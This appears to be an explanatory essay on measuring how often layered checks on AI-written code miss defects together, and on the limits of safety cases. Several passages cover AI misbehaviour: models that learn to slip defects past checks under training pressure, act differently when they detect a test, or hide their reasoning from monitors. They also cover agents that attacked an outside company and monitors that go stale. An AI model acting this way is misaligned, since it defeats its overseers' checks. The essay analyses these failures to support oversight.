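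Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating. Programmers repair each bug that testing reveals, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and use it to predict later rates. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

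The other hope was to use redundant versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. Engineers could measure the individual failure rates and calculate the joint rate. If they can't assume independence, they have to measure the joint rate directly, and joint failures are as rare as the system failures they want to rule out.

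Butler and Finelli suppose that two such versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers might think this confirmed independence. They write that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". Experiments can expose dependence between programs that fail often, but they can't establish independence at rates too low to observe.

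A smaller version of this problem affects the five checks. Suppose the team wants to know whether they jointly miss one defect in 100,000, as expected if they are independent, or one in 1,000 because of a shared blind spot. Kaur measures evidence by comparing how probable a result is under each of two hypotheses. A test of 1,000 defects with no joint misses is only 2.7 times as probable under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for independence. Exactly one joint miss would be about 37 times as probable under the higher rate.

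Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a parallel case in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking how far a clean record should change someone's beliefs. Take a person who initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After n demands without a failure, this person's probability that the next m will also be free of failure is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

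When m equals n, this is about one half. After 300,000 defects with no joint miss, the person should expect about a 50% chance of at least one joint miss in the next 300,000. They can be 95% confident of no joint miss only for about the next 16,000. Anyone who wants more confidence needs strong grounds before testing begins, perhaps from proofs or from experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds could support figures like one in a billion.

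Both arguments are strongest for extreme targets and for systems that receive many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the test would take 16 days if a system received only one input a month and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Code review is closer to the slow system than to flight control. The four automated checks could probably review 300,000 defects, but a human who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 30 working years.

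### Why separate tests are not enough

Testing each check alone takes much less work, because a few hundred defects are enough for a rough estimate of a 10% miss rate. But more of this testing doesn't narrow down the joint rate. With 100,000 defects per check, the team would know each miss rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the Fréchet limit on the joint rate would still be about 10%.

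*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that test an AI agent on the individual steps of a dangerous task, and gives an example of how separate tests can mislead. In the example, the agent succeeds at every step if one hidden condition holds and fails at every step otherwise. If the condition holds in 10% of campaigns, separate tests show a 10% success rate for each of two steps. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the agent completes both steps in 10% of campaigns.

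The same could happen to the five checks if, on one day in ten, a shared service sent them all an old copy of the code. Testing each check on separate days would show a 10% miss rate for each but not the shared cause. Even if the team tests all the checks on the same defects on the same day, it loses evidence of the shared cause if it records only totals. It needs to record which check missed which defect, as Kohli did for his AI judges.

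### Testing each check on what the earlier ones missed

Measuring the joint rate takes less work if testers give each check only the defects that the earlier ones missed, then multiply the resulting miss rates. Suppose a team plants 10,000 serious defects and tests three checks this way, with the human reviewer last.

| Check | Defects received | Defects missed | Miss rate on these defects | 95% range |
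|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 9.4–10.6% |
| Second | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 27–33% |
| Third | 300 | 180 | 60% | 54–66% |

The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 1.8%, compared with 0.1% for three independent checks that each miss 10%. The human reads 300 changes instead of 10,000.

The human's 60% miss rate applies to defects that two other checks have already missed. The same person might miss only 10% of all serious defects. Testing the checks in a different order would change the rates in the table but not the joint rate, so the table's rates are a poor basis for ranking the checks.

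During the test, each check has to work as it does in the real pipeline. If the human normally sees that the other checks have approved a change, the human has to see those approvals in the test too. If a reviewing model normally gets one attempt, the team can't run it five times and keep the best answer.

The ranges widen as fewer defects reach each check, which matters most when a late check performs well. If a fourth check missed two of the remaining 180 defects, its estimated miss rate would be 1.1%, with a 95% range from about 0.1% to 4%. The team can plant more defects to narrow this range. If it started with 100,000, about 1,800 would reach the fourth check, and only the early checks, which use few resources, would have to process them all.

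At 95% confidence, the three upper limits are about 10.5%, 32.5% and 65%, and their product is 2.2%. The team can claim only 85% confidence in this product, because each limit has a 5% chance of being too low and these doubts add up. For 95% confidence overall, it would need about 98.3% confidence in each limit, and the product would rise to 2.3%. Since all the defects in this example came from one set of 10,000, the team can instead count the 180 joint misses directly, which is simpler and gives a slightly lower 95% upper limit of about 2.0%. Multiplication is more useful when the stages have different samples, such as when the human reviews a random tenth of the defects that the automated checks missed.

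*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits are also unsuitable for some later decisions. A check that has missed none of 20 defects has an upper limit of 14%, while one that has missed 100 of 1,000 has a limit just under 12%. A team that compared the limits might replace the first check, although its only known fault is that it has had little testing.

A method that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse appears to need far fewer tests. If three checks each catch all 100 of the defects prepared for them, the 95% upper limit on their joint miss rate is about one in a million. Showing the same limit by testing the three checks together would take three million defects.

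If the first check misses nothing, there are no missed defects to give to the second, so the team has to construct substitutes by hand. The limit holds only if the later checks do at least as well on real missed defects as on the substitutes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption" and point out that the tests don't verify it.

### Planted and natural defects

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from test results. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those that arise in deployment, and good results must reflect a general ability rather than familiarity with the test.

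Planted defects are often easier to find than natural ones. A tool can produce thousands of coding slips by reversing comparisons or deleting lines, while a plausible mistake in business logic takes thought to devise. Suppose the five checks together miss 0.5% of coding slips and 10% of logic mistakes. If 95% of the planted defects are slips and the rest are logic mistakes, the measured joint miss rate is about 1%. If natural defects are half slips and half logic mistakes, the true rate is about 5%.

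A team that knows the natural mix of defects can correct for this by measuring each kind separately and weighting the results. Li and colleagues similarly extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from the deployment tasks in a known way. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of defect that the test leaves out. For example, testers usually create a defect by making the code depart from its specification, so the test would contain no cases of W, the mistaken specification. The checks could catch all 300,000 planted defects while 1% of natural defects still passed every check because of W.

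Large test sets can also contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. If a tool generates 300,000 defects from 100 templates, and the checks either catch or miss all the defects from a template, the team has only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the joint failure rate from a clean test is then 3%.

Defects from the company's own past are more realistic than planted ones, but somebody eventually found all of them, and the hardest defects may still be undiscovered. If the code is public, a reviewing model may also have seen the corrected version in training. It would be sensible to test with both kinds of defect and report the results separately, since a large gap between them would suggest a problem with the planted set.

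### When a check is updated

The results also apply only to the versions tested. Updating one check can make the figures for later, unchanged checks out of date, because it changes which defects reach them. Suppose the team replaces the second check in the table with a better model that misses 100 of the 1,000 defects it receives, down from 300. If the team keeps the human's old miss rate of 60%, it will report a joint rate of 0.6%. But the 100 remaining defects may be the hardest, and the human might miss every one of them, which would make the joint rate 1%.

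An update to the author model can also change the joint miss rate, because it can change which defects arise. The team therefore needs a new test whenever the author or any of the checks changes. If it updates a model every month and can test only 10,000 planted defects each time, it cannot show that the joint miss rate for the current version is below 0.03%, however many defects it has tested over the years. It can combine results from different versions only if it has reason to believe that the rate stayed the same.

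Reusing the same planted defects makes versions easier to compare, but the test gradually loses its value. Each time engineers adjust a prompt or choose a model because it did better on those defects, they fit the pipeline to that set. A separate set that nobody uses for tuning avoids this problem.

### Repeated attempts and selection

So far each defective change has had one chance to pass. An AI agent often revises and resubmits a rejected change, and over many attempts even a small miss rate can let a defect through. If the checks wrongly accept 0.1% of defective submissions, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one acceptance in 1,000 submissions is

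1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If the probability of a joint failure is 0.001 per submission, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% after 100 submissions and about 95% after 3,000. The 3,000 comes from solving the 3/n rule for n, which gives 3 divided by 0.001.

Real resubmissions are rarely independent. A static analyser returns the same result each time it runs on the same code. If the 0.1% consisted of a few defects that the checks always accept, resubmitting any other defect unchanged would never get it accepted. An agent that rewrites the code each time submits a partly new case, so the probability lies between 0.1% and 63%. The team has to measure it on whole sequences of submissions.

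Resubmission also affects how likely an accepted change is to be defective. Suppose the three checks that jointly miss 1.8% of serious defects each wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, independently. On routine work, where 2% of submissions have a serious defect, only about 0.04% of accepted changes have one. Now suppose a task is so hard that 99% of the agent's attempts have a serious defect, and the agent resubmits until the checks accept one. About two thirds of the changes accepted this way will be defective, even though the checks' error rates are the same as before.

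The team should therefore report the risk per task as well as per submission. If every attempt is defective and the outcomes are independent, a 1.8% miss rate per submission gives a 5.3% chance of at least one miss in three attempts and a 17% chance in ten. Handing the task to a person after a fixed number of attempts caps this risk.

Training can have a stronger effect than resubmission. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes the checks, they reward undetected defects as well as sound code. The defects that remain after training are disproportionately ones that the checks miss, even if the model has no representation of the checks and no aim to evade them. A miss rate measured before training therefore no longer applies to the model's defects. Measuring the new rate requires another way to find defects, such as expert review of a random sample of accepted changes.

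A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation once it infers that it is being tested. Evaluators can then learn only what that policy shows about the model's safety, however many trials they run. The 3/n rule would still give a limit of 0.03% after 10,000 clean trials, but the limit would apply only to the model's behaviour under test. The same problem arises when a reviewing model recognises planted defects, because its miss rate on natural defects could be much higher.

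## When a calculated probability can be trusted

The probability a team calculates for its five checks is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The tests may have used unrealistic defects, or the fault tree may leave out the most important cause. A small chance of such a mistake changes little if the estimate is 10%, but it can matter more than everything in the calculation if the estimate is one in 100,000.

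### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

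P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report.

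For the five checks, suppose the team sees a 5% chance that its independence model is false, and that if it is false, all five checks miss the same 10% of serious defects. Then

P(all five miss) = 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

About 0.5% of serious defects pass every check, 500 times the calculated figure of one in 100,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. A sixth independent check would cut the calculated figure to one in a million but leave the overall figure at 0.5%. The team would have to reduce its doubt about the model from 5% to 0.01% to bring the overall figure within a factor of two of one in 100,000.

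The 5% is an assumption, but the 10% has some basis because it is the Fréchet limit for the five checks. Even if the joint miss rate when the model is false is only 1.4%, as in the earlier illustration based on the correlation between Kohli's AI judges, this case still dominates the overall figure, which is about 0.07%, or 70 times the calculated one.

Like the bound for a possibly perfect checker, the 0.5% averages two different situations. A company with 1,000 serious defects a year would release about one defect a century in one situation and about 100 a year in the other.

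When an estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because practically every alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that this asymmetry doesn't hold for estimates in general. The team's figure would be too high by one in 100,000 if the true joint miss rate were zero, but too low by almost ten percentage points at the other extreme.

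The paper also applies its argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made an error in the calculation. If T, M and C mean that each is in order, then

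P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because of its theory. He worked from the flow of heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. The predicted yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because of its model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

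For the five checks, the theory assumes, among other things, that each check has a stable miss rate. The fault tree is the model, and the calculation is a short multiplication. If the team is 99% sure of the theory, 96% sure of the tree given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, it should put the chance that at least one is wrong at about 5%. Having a colleague repeat the multiplication would remove only a tenth of a percentage point of that. The formula also treats calculation errors as independent of errors in the theory and the model, which is questionable, since a hurried team may draw a careless tree and then enter the wrong numbers in it.

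Data on how often careful people make mistakes are indirect. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. From these figures, Ord and colleagues take one in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation by a risk analyst.

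Small error rates add up in a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

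The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on natural collisions of the same kind not having destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. But their corrected limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year for accelerators, was lower than the original. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be very small.

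The probability of disaster if the safety report is flawed is the weakest part of the method when applied to colliders, because nobody has data from which to estimate it. Ord and colleagues use it mainly to show what someone must accept to claim that a collider is safe. They take 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and assume only a one in 10,000 chance that the safety report is flawed. Operating the machine is then acceptable only if the probability of destroying the Earth, given a flawed report, is below 0.15%. They see no good grounds for such a figure without a further argument.

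A very small probability can make an analyst seem to know more than they do. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The analysis of black holes at the LHC that he wrote with Steven Giddings gave no probability of disaster. That was the better choice, because no one could be sure enough of any argument to make the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ matter to a decision.

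### Reducing the doubt

Adding a second argument that doesn't rely on the first can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis for doing this. Its first argument is that black holes from the collider would decay at once. If they didn't, they also couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If that argument fails too, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe.

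Adding a second argument for a calculated figure helps in the same way as adding a second check. If the software team had two independent arguments for its figure, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%, and the overall joint miss rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.026%. But arguments, like checks, can fail together for a shared reason. If both relied on the same unrealistic set of planted defects, that flaw would undermine both, and the joint miss rate would stay at 0.5%.

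Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people reproduce the calculation, having a "red" team argue for the danger against the "blue" team making the assessment, and testing predictions about smaller, more frequent events. The five checks allow this last kind of test, because if all five missed the same 10% of defects, a short joint test would almost certainly expose it. The table shows how a clean test changes the overall figure when the team starts with a 5% doubt about its model. It assumes that the test defects are representative of real ones.

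| Joint miss rate if the model is false | Overall figure before testing | After 100 defects with no joint miss | After 1,000 with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 16,800 | about 1 in 18,200 | about 1 in 34,500 |

Testing a hundred defects is enough to rule out the worst case. The 0.1% case is much harder to rule out, and even after 1,000 clean results it makes the overall probability about three times the calculated one. After a joint test, the remaining concern is therefore a rare kind of defect that all the checks miss, or a test that contains no such defects.

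### Accidents outside the calculation

On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault during powering tests at the LHC developed into an arc, which damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow of helium substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. CERN reassessed the scenario and changed its protection measures. The analysts had considered a helium release but underestimated how large it could be. Refining the probabilities of the events already in a fault tree can't correct that kind of error.

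The best-known nuclear example is the flooding of Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the emergency generators or the switchgear they needed, so even some generators that stayed dry could not supply power. Multiplying the generators' individual failure probabilities would have given a very small probability of losing them all. That figure would have been too low because it assumes the generators fail independently, and the seawater was a single cause that disabled most of them.

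NASA, as described earlier, defends fault trees on the grounds that they rank weaknesses well even when their absolute figures are poor. A ranking holds if the calculation is wrong by a smaller factor than the one separating the items. In the tree with a bypass, changes that skipped review contributed 100 times as much risk as joint failure of the five checks. A 50-fold error in the joint miss rate would not change that order, but the 500-fold increase that came from a 5% doubt about the model would reverse it, with joint failure contributing about five times as much as the bypass.

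Calculated probabilities are more trustworthy for comparing two designs that share the same errors. If a team overestimates its human reviewer in both designs, the comparison may still be sound. At Fukushima, a fault tree could have helped even without probabilities. If someone had entered "seawater reaches the switchgear" under every generator, it would have stood out as a cut set with few events.

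Sakharov's November 2026 paper describes how the LHC and its experiments now organise protection. ATLAS, one of the large detectors, has a control system for routine operation and a separate, redundant Detector Safety System that can override it and put equipment into a safe state. CMS, another experiment, arranges its protection differently to suit its own design. The accelerator also has separate systems for preventing damage to the machine and for keeping people away from it while it runs. The counterpart in a code pipeline would be a release-blocking mechanism that the author agent and its tools can't control.

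Sakharov warns that operators generally can't reduce safety to a set of independent thresholds on a few measurements, partly because of common-cause failures, human actions and the system's history. He proposes treating the whole facility as one combined state, and requiring both that state and the path to the next one to be safe. He offers this as a conceptual framework, not as a substitute for detailed hazard analysis.

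The point about paths matters for AI checks because they change often. Suppose a team replaces its author model and takes a while to update the automated checks. If all four checks miss the new model's typical mistake for 1% of the year, and the human misses 10% of those defects, this period alone lets through one serious defect in 1,000. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a similar gap, which researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI identified in an analysis of AI laboratories. After a laboratory deploys a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

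### Limits on what an analyst may claim

A regulator can deal with model error by refusing very small figures. British assessors commonly reject claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however many redundant parts a system has. The figure calculated for the five checks, one in 100,000, is at the edge of this range, and the pipeline includes a rented model and a person who may be tired.

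Such a cap implies a rough estimate of P(not A). If a system whose safety argument is wrong fails on 10% of demands, a cap of one in 10,000 corresponds to a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, which is close to the rate Ord and colleagues take from retractions. A cap of one in 100,000 corresponds to a one in 10,000 chance, which requires much more confidence in the analyst. Caps are crude because they treat careful and careless arguments alike, but they remove the incentive to add weak checks until the product of the failure probabilities is small enough.

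In layers of protection analysis, chemical engineers multiply the frequency of an initiating event, such as a valve sticking open, by the failure probability of each safeguard. They count a safeguard only if it can be audited and works independently of the initiating event and of every other safeguard they count.

In the five-check example, the initiating event is the author agent's mistake. The same model wrote the tests, so a strict engineer would give them no credit, and would probably exclude the same-family reviewer as well. That leaves the static analyser, the other-family model and the human. If each misses 10% of mistakes, the calculated probability that all three miss one is 1 in 1,000.

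Whether the human reviewer counts as an independent check depends on how the team runs the review. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that Help Net Security reports, an agent submits its code with an account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept that account. A human who reads the account first is no longer independent of the initiating event. That leaves two independent checks, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives one in 100.

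Counting fewer layers gives a more realistic estimate than multiplying the failure probabilities of all five. But the remaining checks can still miss the same hard-to-detect defects, so the engineer needs to test those checks jointly or use a Fréchet bound on the probability that they all fail.

### Does AI have the science that safety engineering needs?

The traditional way to present this evidence is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that safety-critical industries, notably nuclear power, defence and car-making, have accepted safety cases for six decades.

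OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would bring the practice into AI training. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

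The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, using versions of the model from the training run. They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can rewrite, and use a live monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run if it detects dangerous behaviour. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment.

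In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the layered approach to deployment and reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI writes that its layers reduce dependence on any single safeguard. It also writes that the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents attacked an outside company, showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. The layers provide less protection together if a single cause can weaken several of them. Monitoring works better when a model writes out its intention to cheat, so training that taught a model both to cheat and to hide its reasoning would weaken alignment and monitoring at once. Under one of the September guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for disguising it.

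In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, argues that anyone who tries to apply safety engineering to highly capable AI soon meets unsolved scientific problems. These problems make it unclear how to use the methods, or whether the methods work at all. Long considers these the problems of agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

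In Long's account of ordinary practice, trouble could start with how an engineer defines the system and its operating conditions. The engineer first draws a system boundary around the parts that the designer is responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument omits some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. The engineer then specifies the operating conditions under which the system has to be safe, usually considering intended use rather than deliberate misuse.

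Each step is straightforward for a pump. The system boundary is harder to draw for an AI agent with network access, and a boundary around the sandbox would have left Hugging Face outside the system. Listing the operating conditions is harder still for a model that people use for almost any task. Unlike a pump, a capable agent may also try many routes past its safeguards, including combinations of failures that no engineer thought to list. Drawing on their work with systems such as aircraft flight control, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) worried that the system boundaries in AI safety frameworks are too narrow.

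Long's doubt is about what Ord and colleagues call T, the adequacy of the theory. Defenders of safety cases can answer that writing one is a good way to find out which theory is missing. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, using both proofs and experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four claims, including that the system won't become significantly less honest during deployment, and lists the open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing. If Long is right about agent foundations, problems from that field should appear on such lists.

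Long's side can reasonably reply that documenting an unsolved problem doesn't make the argument any less likely to be wrong, and that the six-decade record comes largely from machines whose physics engineers understood. A developer under commercial pressure might also treat a well-organised document with a central gap as permission to proceed. OpenAI can respond that several of its measures don't depend on a theory of agents. Write-once records preserve evidence for an investigation whatever the agent's goals are, and closing one hole in a sandbox improves it even if others remain.

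The two positions differ more over conclusions than over documents. Long's objection is weak against the five checks on a code change, because a team can define a serious defect, plant some and count how many the checks miss together. It is much stronger against a claim that a more capable model will keep behaving as it did in training, because there is no accepted theory for deriving the probability. A regulator could reasonably require OpenAI's documentation today and still reject any small probability of failure that a developer offered for that claim.
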